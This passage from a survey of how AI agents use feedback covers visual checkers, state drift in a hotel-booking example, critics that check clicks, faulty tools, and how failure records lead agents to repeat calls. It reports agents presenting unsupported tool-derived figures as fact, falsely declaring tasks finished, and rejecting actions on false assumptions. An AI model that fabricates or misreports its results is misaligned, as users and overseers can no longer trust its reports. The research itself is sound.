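The gains with Sonnet 4.5 in every role are harder to attribute only to seeing the rendered page. After one round, its score for meeting the request rose by 8.5% when the judge read the code, but by only 1.5% when the judge looked at the picture. The smaller model had gained more when judged on the picture (11.2%) than on the code (7.4%). Sonnet's pages may already have looked good, leaving little room for visual improvement. Revision still helped, perhaps because it gave the model another chance to work on the code.

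### A checker with code, pictures or both

Reux and colleagues used 100 requests to edit TikZ drawings, such as removing a shark's teeth. One model edited the code, and a checker scored the result and wrote feedback, for up to five rounds. They kept the checker the same but gave it either the code before and after the edit, the pictures before and after, or both. Eight people rated how well the drawings followed the instructions.

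The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash recognised perfect edits, both its own and those made by a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-30B. Precision falls when Gemini accepts faulty edits, and recall falls when it rejects perfect ones.

| Checker's evidence | Qwen's edits: precision | Qwen's edits: recall | Gemini's edits: precision | Gemini's edits: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 53.3% | 93.7% | 68.3% | 96.7% |
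| Pictures | 67.4% | 91.9% | 76.2% | 82.2% |
| Both | 69.1% | 85.7% | 71.2% | 95.2% |

When Gemini checked Qwen's edits using code alone, nearly half of those it accepted were imperfect. With pictures, about a third were. On Gemini's own edits, the rank correlation between the checker's scores and people's ratings, which would be 1 if both put the drawings in the same order, rose from 0.17 with code to 0.46 with pictures. These results suggest that pictures made the judgments more accurate, although the checkers didn't judge exactly the same drawings, because each checker's feedback led to different revisions.

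Even so, the checker accepted many faulty drawings. Its F1 score reached at most 0.815, while another of the study's checkers, built from image-analysis tools, got its best F1 on Gemini's edits, 0.751, by accepting every drawing. When Qwen checked its own edits, it couldn't make use of the pictures, and only about 30% of the edits it accepted were perfect with or without them.

More accurate judgments didn't always lead to better revisions. Qwen began with 20 to 24 perfect edits out of 100. Feedback from Gemini added as many as 17 more when the checker could read the code, but at most 11 when it had only the pictures. A checker can detect a misplaced shape from a picture, but it may need the code to identify what to change. *Simple Test-Time Refinement for Plot-to-Code Generation via Visual-Code Diagnostics* (2026) builds on this idea for charts. Its checker receives the pictures and the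 code, and returns the type of error and the lines that probably caused it. The model then rewrites only those lines.

Gemini got about 75 edits right at the first attempt, and feedback from its own checks added only a few. Reux and colleagues then replaced the written feedback with a score for how closely a drawing resembled versions that people had already rated perfect. This raised the number of correct edits to as many as 85, because the loop ended once a drawing was right. A fixed message that the edit had not been applied made Gemini's results worse, but it helped Qwen, which had far fewer correct drawings that further changes could damage.

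### Checking against a target picture

When the task is to copy an existing chart or page, a program can compare the agent's picture with the original. In *RECODE* (2025), a model answers questions about a chart by first writing code that redraws it. If it misreads a value of 75 as 72, the redrawn point is visibly lower than in the original. The wrong figure on the sales slide didn't stand out, because there was no correct slide to compare it with.

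A target also lets the model reject bad revisions. RECODE writes five new versions in each round and keeps the one whose pixels differ least from the original. *Improved Iterative Refinement for Chart-to-Code Generation via Structured Instruction* (2025) accepts a revision only if a combination of several similarity measures improves. These measures can miss some damage, such as a single wrong digit in a label, but they keep the model from replacing a good chart with a plainly worse one.

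Models have more trouble when they must compare their page with the target page themselves. *LiveWorkspace* (November 2026) points out that a model with screenshots of both still has to work out which parts correspond. The system therefore keeps an explicit record of both pages and gives the model a list of the differences.

Looking at the rendered result helps little when the first copy is already close to the original. Liu and colleagues found that, on 80 difficult web pages, VF-Coder scored less than 2 points out of 100 higher than a single attempt on the positions, colours and sizes of elements, and slightly lower on text.

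### Looking again at the same picture

A screenshot of a new slide gives the agent information that it didn't have when it wrote the HTML. Looking again at a picture it has already seen is closer to rereading. In October 2026, Huang, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of a second look in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* Their benchmark, the Embodied Agent Arena, has 1,000 tasks on understanding scenes and controlling robots. They had GPT-6 Astra and a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 27B, review their own first answers to 46 of these tasks.

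In one condition, the models reconsidered the original images and their answers. In a second, they also received enlarged crops of the images. A third condition added measurements from specialist vision programs and allowed more and longer responses. The table gives the number of correct answers to 18 questions about spatial relations.

| Model | First answer | Review | Review with crops | Review with measurements |
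|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 11 |

With crops, Qwen corrected two of its eight wrong answers (25%) and changed four of its ten right answers to wrong ones (40%). In one case, it had correctly answered that a girl's back was facing a car, then changed the answer to her left side. It made the same mistake when it reviewed the picture without crops.

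A crop may not help with such a question, because judging which way the girl faces relative to the car requires seeing both, and an enlarged view of one may leave out the other. The measurements did add new information, and Qwen answered one more question correctly with them, although the longer responses could also explain the improvement.

Eighteen questions are too few to show that crops are harmful in general. On questions about distances and camera positions, crops improved three of Qwen's results and four of GPT-6 Astra's, and worsened one for each model. Reviewing the images also helped Qwen with a more mechanical fault. When asked to mark part of an object with a rectangle, Qwen drew six of its nine rectangles beyond the edge of the image. Review without crops brought all six back inside, but none of the nine then matched the correct region well enough to count as a success.

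The crops came from photographs and scenes the models had to interpret, not from their own work, so the results don't contradict the gains from rendering a slide or running a program. But they show that adding images to a review doesn't guarantee better judgments.

### Defects that models fail to see

Some models miss small movements that the strongest models notice. Huang and colleagues tested whether models noticed that an object had moved between two images. With the camera fixed, the case most like comparing two screenshots of the same page, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon noticed the movement in all 50 trials, while Qwen 3.5 27B missed it in all 50. When the viewpoint changed a lot between the images, GPT-6 Astra missed 26 movements and Gemini 4 Argon missed 37.

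Models are often better at finding an object than at judging where it ends. Huang and colleagues asked models to mark, with a point and with a rectangle, the part of an object that a person would hold or use. Qwen 3.5 397B, a large open model, put the point in the right region in 114 of 350 attempts but drew a good enough rectangle in only 19. GPT-6 Astra succeeded with the point in 211 attempts and with the rectangle in 163. Detecting overflow and overlap requires judging where elements end, so a model with this weakness might recognise every element of a slide and still miss that two of them touch. However, the test used photographs of tools and furniture, and edges on a slide are usually sharper.

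Reux and colleagues examined 138 steps in which a model revised a drawing after feedback from a checker. When the feedback was wrong, it usually described something that wasn't in the picture or the instruction, or misinterpreted the instruction. Correct feedback sometimes failed too, because it was too vague to act on or because it criticised the drawing in general without addressing the edit the user had requested.

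An agent can miss defects that its model is able to see. Rendering defects can be as obvious as a blank slide, yet DeepPresenter's agent reported fewer than half as many of them as a critic running on the same model. If most of the critic's reports were correct, the agent could have seen many of the defects it missed.

Other faults don't appear in a screenshot. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code for visual work, notes that a web page can match its target picture exactly while its buttons do nothing, its links lead nowhere, or it loses what the user entered. A screenshot shows the page in only one state and at one window size. To find these faults, an agent has to use the page and check what changes after each action, as VF-Coder's operator and Anthropic's browser-using evaluator do.

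## Feedback from tools and changing environments

A booking site or a simulated house can change from one step to the next, with or without the agent's involvement, whereas a slide changes only when the agent edits it. An agent in a changing environment therefore has to track the current state, such as which date it has selected or what is in its shopping cart, and its belief about that state can stop matching the real one.

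### A click on the wrong date

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel room for the night of Friday 12 March. The agent opens the hotel's website and receives a screenshot showing a calendar. It writes in its trace that it will click on 12 March, then specifies the click in pixel coordinates. The click lands one row too low, on Friday 19 March.

The website accepts the click because 19 March is a valid date. The next screenshot shows the 19 highlighted, but the agent is already looking for the search button. It writes "12 March selected, now search for rooms". Its next steps would be reasonable if that were true. It compares real rooms and prices for the wrong night, picks the cheapest room with breakfast and enters the guest's name.

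Comparing the trace with the request won't expose the error, since the date is 12 March in both. (Rereading the trace would have exposed the error on the sales slide, because the 2024 column was mentioned there, while the slide itself looked fine.) The agent has to read the date on the screen and compare it with the one in its trace. If it first does this on the payment page, it must go back, change the date and search again, because the room may cost more on the 12th or be unavailable. If it checks the calendar right after the click, it only has to repeat the click.

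Every screenshot after the click contained the right information. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term "state drift" for cases like this, where the current fact is in the agent's context but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version. Better retrieval can't help because the agent already has the information, and more reasoning may not help either. On 50 questions from a test of long-term memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with reasoning switched on, though a difference of that size could easily be chance in so small a sample.

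### Beliefs that go out of date

An agent's beliefs can also become wrong when the environment changes after it last looked. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, measured this in three simulated worlds where they knew the true state. Their agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and kept a list of beliefs, such as where an object was or whether a tool was available. They measured accuracy as the share of these beliefs that matched the true state.

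The agent could use a step to probe, which returned the true value of one item but did not advance the task. Song and Cai's method, EnvProbe, chose what to probe by adding up four scores: the item's importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the last check and the agent's own uncertainty. On tasks with tools that depended on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were right at the end with EnvProbe, compared with 31.3% when it probed at regular intervals. In the two spatial worlds, where things could change without the agent acting, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. The case for probing is weaker in the spatial worlds, because an agent that never probed got 38.7% right in another of the paper's comparisons.

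Leaving the agent's own uncertainty out of the score raised belief accuracy on the tool tasks to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. Song and Cai attribute such losses to probes using up steps that the task needed. They also point out that an agent that checks only what it is unsure about will never check a confident error. This kind of checking would have missed the hotel agent's error, because the agent had no doubts about its date.

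### Searching instead of remembering

The oldest evidence comes from question answering, where the environment is Wikipedia. For their 2022 comparison of ReAct with chain of thought alone, Yao and colleagues labelled by hand 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one article, and the model was Google's PaLM-540B. The full breakdown of the wrong answers was:

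| Cause of failure | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 56% | 0% |
| Other reasoning errors | 16% | 47% |
| Search returned nothing useful | not applicable | 23% |
| Right answer, but worded differently from the official one | 28% | 29% |

Chain of thought answered 29.4% of all the questions correctly and ReAct 27.4%, so the two methods failed about equally often. Search replaced one kind of error with others. But it made the correct answers more trustworthy, because 14% of chain of thought's correct answers rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% of ReAct's.

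ReAct's reasoning errors included repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop. Its search tool was also weak, returning only the first five sentences of an article and only if the agent gave the right title.

Combining ReAct with a vote among chains of thought worked better than either alone. On HotpotQA, the best combination tried ReAct first. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, the model wrote 21 separate chains of thought and took the most common answer. This got 35.1% right, compared with 33.4% for the vote alone. On Fever, a test of whether claims are true, the best combination started with the vote and searched only if no answer won at least half the votes, which was a useful sign that the model couldn't answer reliably on its own. This got 64.6% right, compared with 60.4% for the vote and 60.9% for ReAct.

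The thoughts that a ReAct agent writes can mislead it. *ReflAct* (2025) compared agents on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The ReAct agent failed some tasks that an agent writing no thoughts completed. An agent that instead reflected on its current state in relation to its goal was never the only one to fail a task.

### Looking up facts before acting

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines 30 failed runs by a GPT-5-mini agent on ALFWorld and 30 on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for email, shopping and payments. It calls a failure "incomplete" if the agent never looked up a fact it needed, and "overlooked" if the fact was already in its context. On AppWorld, 11 failures were incomplete and 10 were overlooked. On ALFWorld, 8 were incomplete and 20 were overlooked. Most of the rest were logic errors or misreadings of the task. A language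 model assigned the AppWorld labels, so those counts are approximate.

The wrong hotel date is an example of an "overlooked" failure. In an example of an "incomplete" failure, a user asked the agent to delete a payment card from several apps, but the agent deleted it from one and assumed that no other app had it.

ACCORD checks every action that would change the environment, such as placing an order, before it is carried out. A separate grounding agent receives the proposed action, the task and the history so far. It searches the history for relevant facts and can look up others with read-only calls. If the facts conflict with the action, it blocks the action and adds the facts to the main agent's context, without its own opinion. Suppose the user wants everything on a checklist, but the cart already contains three other items. The grounding agent finds them by opening the cart before the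 order goes through, and the main agent then orders only what is on the list.

The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks completed. "Prompts only" means the main agent had no grounding agent and was prompted to explore the apps first and inspect their contents instead of guessing.

| Model | Method | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | ReAct | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Self-Refine | 60.1% | 40.1% |
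| GPT-5-mini | Prompts only | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | ACCORD | 78.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReAct | 88.1% | 73.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ACCORD | 92.3% | 84.2% |

With Self-Refine, the agent reconsidered each write action before executing it, but without looking anything up. Jiang and colleagues found that the agent often rejected actions because of false assumptions about the apps.

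ACCORD adds both a new reader and new evidence, and the prompts-only row helps to separate their effects. The prompts account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points that GPT-5-mini gained on the harder tasks, and 8.3 of the 14.3 it gained on the normal tasks, so most of the improvement came from getting the original agent to look at the apps. Timing also mattered. A prompt that only told the agent to survey the apps at the start lowered completion of the normal tasks to 61.9%, perhaps because the facts were far back in the context when the agent needed them.

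### Checking where a click will land

Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, trained a critic to check the coordinates of each click before the agent makes it. The harness marks the exact point on a screenshot where the click would land. The critic identifies what is under the marker, predicts what the click will do and judges whether that serves the task. If the click looks wrong, the critic explains why and the agent proposes another action. For example, the agent's stated intention may be "click on 12 March" when its coordinates fall on the 19th, an error that a reviewer who reads only the intention will miss. Checking before the click is particularly useful for actions that are hard to undo.

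The researchers hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the training examples so that the critic could not rely on it. Without this step, success fell from 51.5% to 47.1% on Android tasks but did not change on web tasks. The critic also compares the screenshots from before and after each action and keeps a short record of what the agent has actually achieved.

The critic, a model with only 8 billion parameters, raised Gemini 3 Flash's average success rate across web, Android and Windows benchmarks from 41.4% to 50.4%, and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 31.0% to 38.3%. The same small model without the training, when given a general prompt for criticism, slightly lowered both agents' success rates.

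On the web tasks, checking clicks alone raised Gemini's success rate from 30.0% to 35.1%, keeping a record of progress alone raised it to 42.9%, and doing both raised it to 45.5%. Losing track of progress seems to have caused more failures than misplaced clicks did. The full system increased the Qwen agent's time per step from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

### Pictures with and without a message

Whether an agent notices a failed action also depends on how the environment reports it. *VisGym* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 in 17 visual environments, including mazes, puzzles and robot arms. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded on only 46.6% of the easy versions and 26.0% of the hard ones.

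Normally, each action returned a new picture and a short text, for example that the agent had hit a wall. When the researchers removed the text in four of the environments, average success fell for all four models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that walks into a wall can in principle tell from the unchanged picture that it hasn't moved, but the models often needed the message. The text also reported badly formatted commands, which a picture can't explain, so losing those reports may account for some of the drop. For the hotel agent, a line reading "You have selected 19 March" would probably be more useful than a highlight on a calendar.

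Old images can also make performance worse. Wang and colleagues found that models generally did better with about four turns of history than with one, but worse again with the full history. More history kept helping in some cases, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in a flat maze.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An agent that notices a wrong date on the payment page still has to work out which step caused it. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 1,821 recorded runs on six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores and web shopping. A model reads a finished run and has to identify whether anything went wrong, at which steps, and why.

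GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, correctly judged whether anything went wrong about 94% and 95% of the time. The researchers chose the runs because they contained failures, so a model that always reported a problem would probably also have scored well. Both models got all three answers right for fewer than 30% of the runs, and they most often got the cause wrong.

The researchers then put agents in a situation where they could make a similar mistake. Agents avoided repeating single-step mistakes 48.5% of the time when the model's reflection on the earlier run had answered all three questions correctly, and 37.3% of the time otherwise. The paper's figures imply a rate of only about 21% when the model had found the right step but misunderstood the cause. A wrong explanation may have steered the agent towards the wrong remedy. But this is a correlation, and some mistakes may be easier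 both to explain and to avoid.

### Reasoning instead of looking

An agent can also miss feedback from its environment by predicting what an action would do instead of trying it. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in 4,018 attempts by 19 models, from the o1 generation and earlier, to fix real software faults. They describe three patterns. Some agents planned at length and did little. Some issued a series of actions at once, assuming each would work. Others stopped because they had predicted the outcome, without running anything to confirm it.

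Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each attempt from 0 to 10 on how much the agent relied on its own reasoning rather than feedback, without being told whether the fix had worked. Attempts by reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as those by other models, and models with higher scores fixed fewer faults. Harder faults could explain part of the link between higher scores and fewer fixes, since they might lead to both more reasoning and more failures.

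Another result is harder to explain that way. With low reasoning effort, o1 fixed 21.0% of the faults, or 27.3% when the researchers ran it twice on each fault and kept the attempt with the lower score. Both attempts were at the same fault, so the score must reflect something about the attempt itself. With high reasoning effort, o1 fixed 29.1%, but this cost $1,400, compared with $800 for the two low-effort runs.

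### When the observation is misleading

Checking outputs doesn't help if what the agent sees is wrong or incomplete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into the tools of four agents, including DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In 2,100 runs, the agents reached the right answer 45.6% of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact ("fabrication") 17.3% of the time.

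The fabrication rate depended heavily on the kind of fault. When the system denied permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in an honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. The agent had added the rows correctly, so its reasoning would have looked sound on rereading. Calling the tool again would have returned the same incomplete data, so the agent needed another source, such as a separate count of the rows.

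Reasoning still reduced fabrication, which rose by 8.3 percentage points when the researchers removed the chain of thought. An agent that thinks about a result before using it has a chance to notice that something is missing.

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor that ran on a stronger model and did some of its checks with ordinary code. The code looked for the answer's main figures in the tools' outputs and recalculated totals from the rows the tools returned. With the monitor, correct answers rose to 56.3% and fabrication fell to 10.8%. But the $32,000 total would pass the code checks, because it agrees with the incomplete data.

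An empty result is ambiguous in a different way. If a search for rooms on 12 March finds nothing, the hotel may be full, or the agent may have misspelled the hotel's name. Useless searches caused 23% of ReAct's failures, and some of them returned empty results.

A success message may mean only that the software accepted a command. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed parts in computer-aided design software. Working in a single pass, they declared the part finished in 153 of 156 attempts, but only 64.1% of those declarations were right. In 22 attempts, the software produced a valid, displayable solid that failed at least one check against the user's request.

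Sometimes a tool reports success but returns a wrong number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that unprotected agents gave wrong answers in 74.0% of such cases. A program can catch some of these errors with a consistency check, such as whether monthly figures add up to the annual total. But when the harness only warned the agents that a result had failed a check, they still gave wrong answers 70.1% of the time. A short prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. The paper's own system withholds a result if it repeatedly fails a check that cannot itself be mistaken, which prevents wrong answers but doesn't recover the right ones.

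The fault may also lie between the agent and the tool, such as in the wrapper code that passes requests and replies. A wrapper that drops the second page of results, for instance, makes a working service look as if it has less data than it does. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, concludes that developers need to test the whole chain, including the wrapper.

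An agent can check a suspicious reply more easily in some environments than in others. *Drift-Bench* (2026) contrasts files and databases, which an agent can inspect with further commands, with online services whose internal state it can't see. For example, an agent can open a file it has just written, but after sending a request to a service, it may have only the reply as evidence.

Stale information is especially hard to spot when nothing looks different. *GLOVE* (2026) tests agents in a simulated shop where "warm color" first means yellow and later red. The page and the instructions stay the same, so an agent relying on its memory would keep choosing yellow until poor results showed that yellow was no longer correct.

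Even plain error messages and other noise lower the scores of strong models. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) logged 177,700 tool replies across nine benchmarks, and about 14% were errors. On one set of conversational tasks, noise in the tool replies lowered GPT-5.2's score from 81% to 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 73% to 57%.

Dong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover from such faults. They compared successful and failed runs of the same task and had another model turn the differences into written rules for recovery. Qwen3-8B then continued the failed runs with access to these rules. The researchers kept the continuations that succeeded, removed the rules from them and trained the model on what remained. They then trained it further using reinforcement learning with some faulty tools. Its score with noise rose from 14.1% to 38.4%. Its score without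 noise rose more, from 26.2% to 62.1%, so the model had mostly improved at the tasks in general. Noise lowered its score by 46% before the training and by 38% afterwards.

Finally, an observation can be accurate but come too early to show an error's effects. Right after the click on 19 March, the site works normally and offers plenty of rooms. Song and Cai found a similar delay in their spatial worlds. In 49% of episodes, the agent's beliefs became unreliable before its actions began to fail, while the reverse happened in only 1.3%. An agent that waits for an action to fail before checking its beliefs may already have taken several steps based on a false belief.

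## Why agents fail to act on the feedback they receive

An agent can receive accurate feedback right after a mistake and still repeat the mistake. If its accuracy doesn't improve, the feedback may have contained nothing useful, or the agent may have failed to use it. A developer needs to know which happened, because better feedback won't help an agent that ignores what it already gets.

### What outside feedback adds

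Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much a user's complaint helps a model fix its answer. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, excluding matters of taste, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then wanting it to be vegan. A model revised each answer twice, once with the complaint and once with only an instruction to improve it. The researchers repeated this with 2,000 answers in which Gemini 3 Flash had planted an error, for example by swapping cause and effect. The table shows how often the revision resolved the issue, as judged by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

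| Reviser | Issues | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted | 42.7% | 77.9% |

On the real issues, the complaint cut the share that Gemini 3 Flash left unresolved from 30% to 11%, so the model could fix most of the problems it had missed once somebody pointed them out. Qwen3-8B's unresolved share fell by more percentage points, but was still 47% after the complaint. Both models received the same complaints, so the gap between them comes from the models rather than the feedback. These figures are rough because the judge agreed poorly with human annotators on real issues (Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though it agreed well with them on planted errors (0.81).

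A harness can also discard a good revision. When the judge saw only the user's question and the two revisions, it often failed to pick the one that had fixed the problem. In planted cases where only the revision made with feedback was right, the judge, which could also declare a tie, preferred that revision 80.9% of the time for Qwen3-8B but only 54.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. A judge that hasn't seen the feedback may therefore discard a correction made in response to it.

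### Accurate hints and persistent errors

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models much better feedback than most users provide. When a solver model answered a question wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and for some tasks a full worked solution, explained which step was wrong and how to proceed without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds. The loop stopped at the first right answer, so the solver could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

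The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, all from late 2024 or early 2025. The nine tasks covered mathematics, trivia, general knowledge, graduate-level science, and five-digit multiplication under both the normal rules and unfamiliar ones borrowed from hexadecimal arithmetic.

Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a solver would reach if it used all the feedback. Even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 points short of that ceiling on AIME 2024 and 3 to 8 points short on the science questions of GPQA. Both Claude models became almost perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no model exceeded 20% when the rules were unfamiliar.

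Detailed feedback helped Llama 4 Maverick reach 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. But it didn't fully use even that simple verdict. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that crossed off each rejected one would be right by its fourth attempt. Maverick reached only about 86% after ten attempts when told only that its answers were wrong. On other multiple-choice tests, the researchers saw solvers repeatedly choose the same one or two wrong options.

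To find out why errors persisted, o4-mini was used to classify the questions that Claude 3.7 never got right in four of the tasks. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", where the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver didn't incorporate it. Bad feedback accounted for at most 30.8%. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked. The 100% figures are probably based on few questions, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. "Resistance" is also a broad label, because a solver may accept that a step is wrong and still be unable to correct it.

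Several other explanations don't fit the results. Solvers that were more confident in their first answers were no less likely to correct them. Answers about well-known subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, were no harder to correct than answers about obscure ones. The number of reasoning steps made little difference. The models got stuck on mostly different questions, so a few impossible questions can't be responsible. The blind spot for errors in a model's own turn can't fully explain the result either, because the solver had already received feedback that its answer was wrong.

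Making the output more random in each round hardly helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the ceiling. Jiang and colleagues suggest training as the next step. RLEF's random-feedback test supports this, since its trained models repaired far fewer programs when the details of the feedback were irrelevant.

### How recording a failure can encourage a repeat

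When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds both the call and the error message to the context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this makes the model less likely to write the same call again. The measure is the corrective gain,

*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C*, *a*, *o*)

where π(*a* | *C*) is the probability that the model writes the action *a* in the context *C*, and *o* is the error message. Suppose the hotel agent searches for rooms with the date written as "12 March", and the tool replies that it needs "2027-03-12". If the probability of writing the failed call falls from 10% to 2%, the gain is ln(0.10/0.02), or about 1.6. If the probability rises to 50%, the gain is −1.6, and the feedback has backfired.

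Gumaan tested six models on a simulated office with tools for tasks such as managing a calendar and finding contacts. The gain was negative for all six, averaging about −1.03 per token, which multiplies the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. Among four possible actions (the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Three of the models also tried to repair faulty Python programs, given real error messages, and the gain per token was about the same.

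The failure record puts the text of the call into the context and reports that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the tool had received the call. The probability of a repeat rose almost as much as it had with the error message, so 83% of the effect came from having the call's text in the context, which the models copied. Because the correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, it also became more likely, but by much less.

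This explains why rewording the message helped so little. Neither shortening it nor adding a hint about the right argument made a clear difference, and an instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't make repeats less likely. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure, such as that an argument had the wrong format, removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that the attempt had failed reduced copying at least as much, but it doesn't help the agent write a better call.

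### Deleting the failed attempt

Another option is to delete the failed attempt and let the agent retry from a clean context. Gumaan compared this with other remedies by letting Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own actions on 24 tasks, with up to six steps per task. A run counted as a "loop" if it used all its steps and repeated an action.

| How the harness handled a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
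|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Also told the agent not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept the record but blocked the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the failed attempt made repetition much worse because the model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Deletion restored the context that had led to the failed call, so the agent made the same call again. With random sampling, the second attempt could differ, but the failed call would still be likely.

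Less repetition didn't lead to more success. Blocking the failed call left the success rate unchanged, and in one run the agent kept the bad call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. In 18% of its actions, the agent wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a tool call, and changing the failure record would not fix this. Telling the agent not to repeat calls raised its success rate by 17 points, but Gumaan found no clear reduction in repeats that would explain the gain.

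*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends clearing the context before every retry. Its argument is based on a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. Yang attributes the 17.4-point shortfall to failed attempts left in the context. A model with a lower success rate for retries fits the data almost exactly, but that rate was calculated from the same 81.2%, so the fit is not evidence for the explanation. The paper also reports that an agent that started afresh each time solved 49.5% of problems within five attempts, when independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. Some problems are hard for an agent every time, which can produce a shortfall even when no failed attempts are left in the context.

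There is better evidence that old errors can cause new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers they looked up in a dictionary. They replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. Models updated the total less accurately when the history contained more mistakes. This happened with larger models too, but not with reasoning models. The task also differs from a failed tool call because the old totals came with no error message, so the agent had nothing to learn from keeping them.

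### What changes in larger models

Gumaan's models had only 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The effect was weaker in the larger models of each family, but the study couldn't show whether it disappears at the sizes developers normally use for agents. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) calculated the same measure for open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. This time the gain was positive, at +0.45 per token for the smaller models and +0.52 for the larger ones. Recording the failure usually made a repeat less likely, and made it more likely in only about 12% of cases. The two studies also used different tools and errors, so size may not be the only reason for the reversal. Neither tested the leading commercial models.

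*SciAgentGym* (2026), a set of science tasks, provides similar, though indirect, evidence. It found that weaker models tended to get stuck repeating calls after an error, while the best ones stopped repeating them. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls per task and got 23.4% right, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and got 41.3% right.

A positive gain isn't always good, because sometimes the right response to an error is to repeat the same call. If a server is briefly unavailable, the call will probably work a moment later. But after such temporary errors, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did.

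Woo and colleagues then gave the models explicit advice, for example that the failure was temporary and a retry should succeed. After temporary errors, Qwen3-32B repeated the call 32% of the time without the advice, 55% with the advice at the end of the tool's reply, and 100% when the harness put the error and the advice in a note in the user's message. The advice was identical, so the difference between 55% and 100% must come from how the harness presented it. When the harness used the note, it also removed the failed call and its result, so the difference may not come from position alone.

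Removing the failed exchange caused trouble when the right response was to stop. If a tool refuses access, the agent should report the problem instead of calling again. Llama-3.3-70B did so 95% of the time with the ordinary record, but only 2% of the time when the harness replaced the failed exchange with the note. When the harness kept the exchange and added the note in a new user turn, the model stopped every time. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 98% of cases when the harness added the note this way, and in none when the note replaced the exchange. The other models showed little difference between these two forms of the note.

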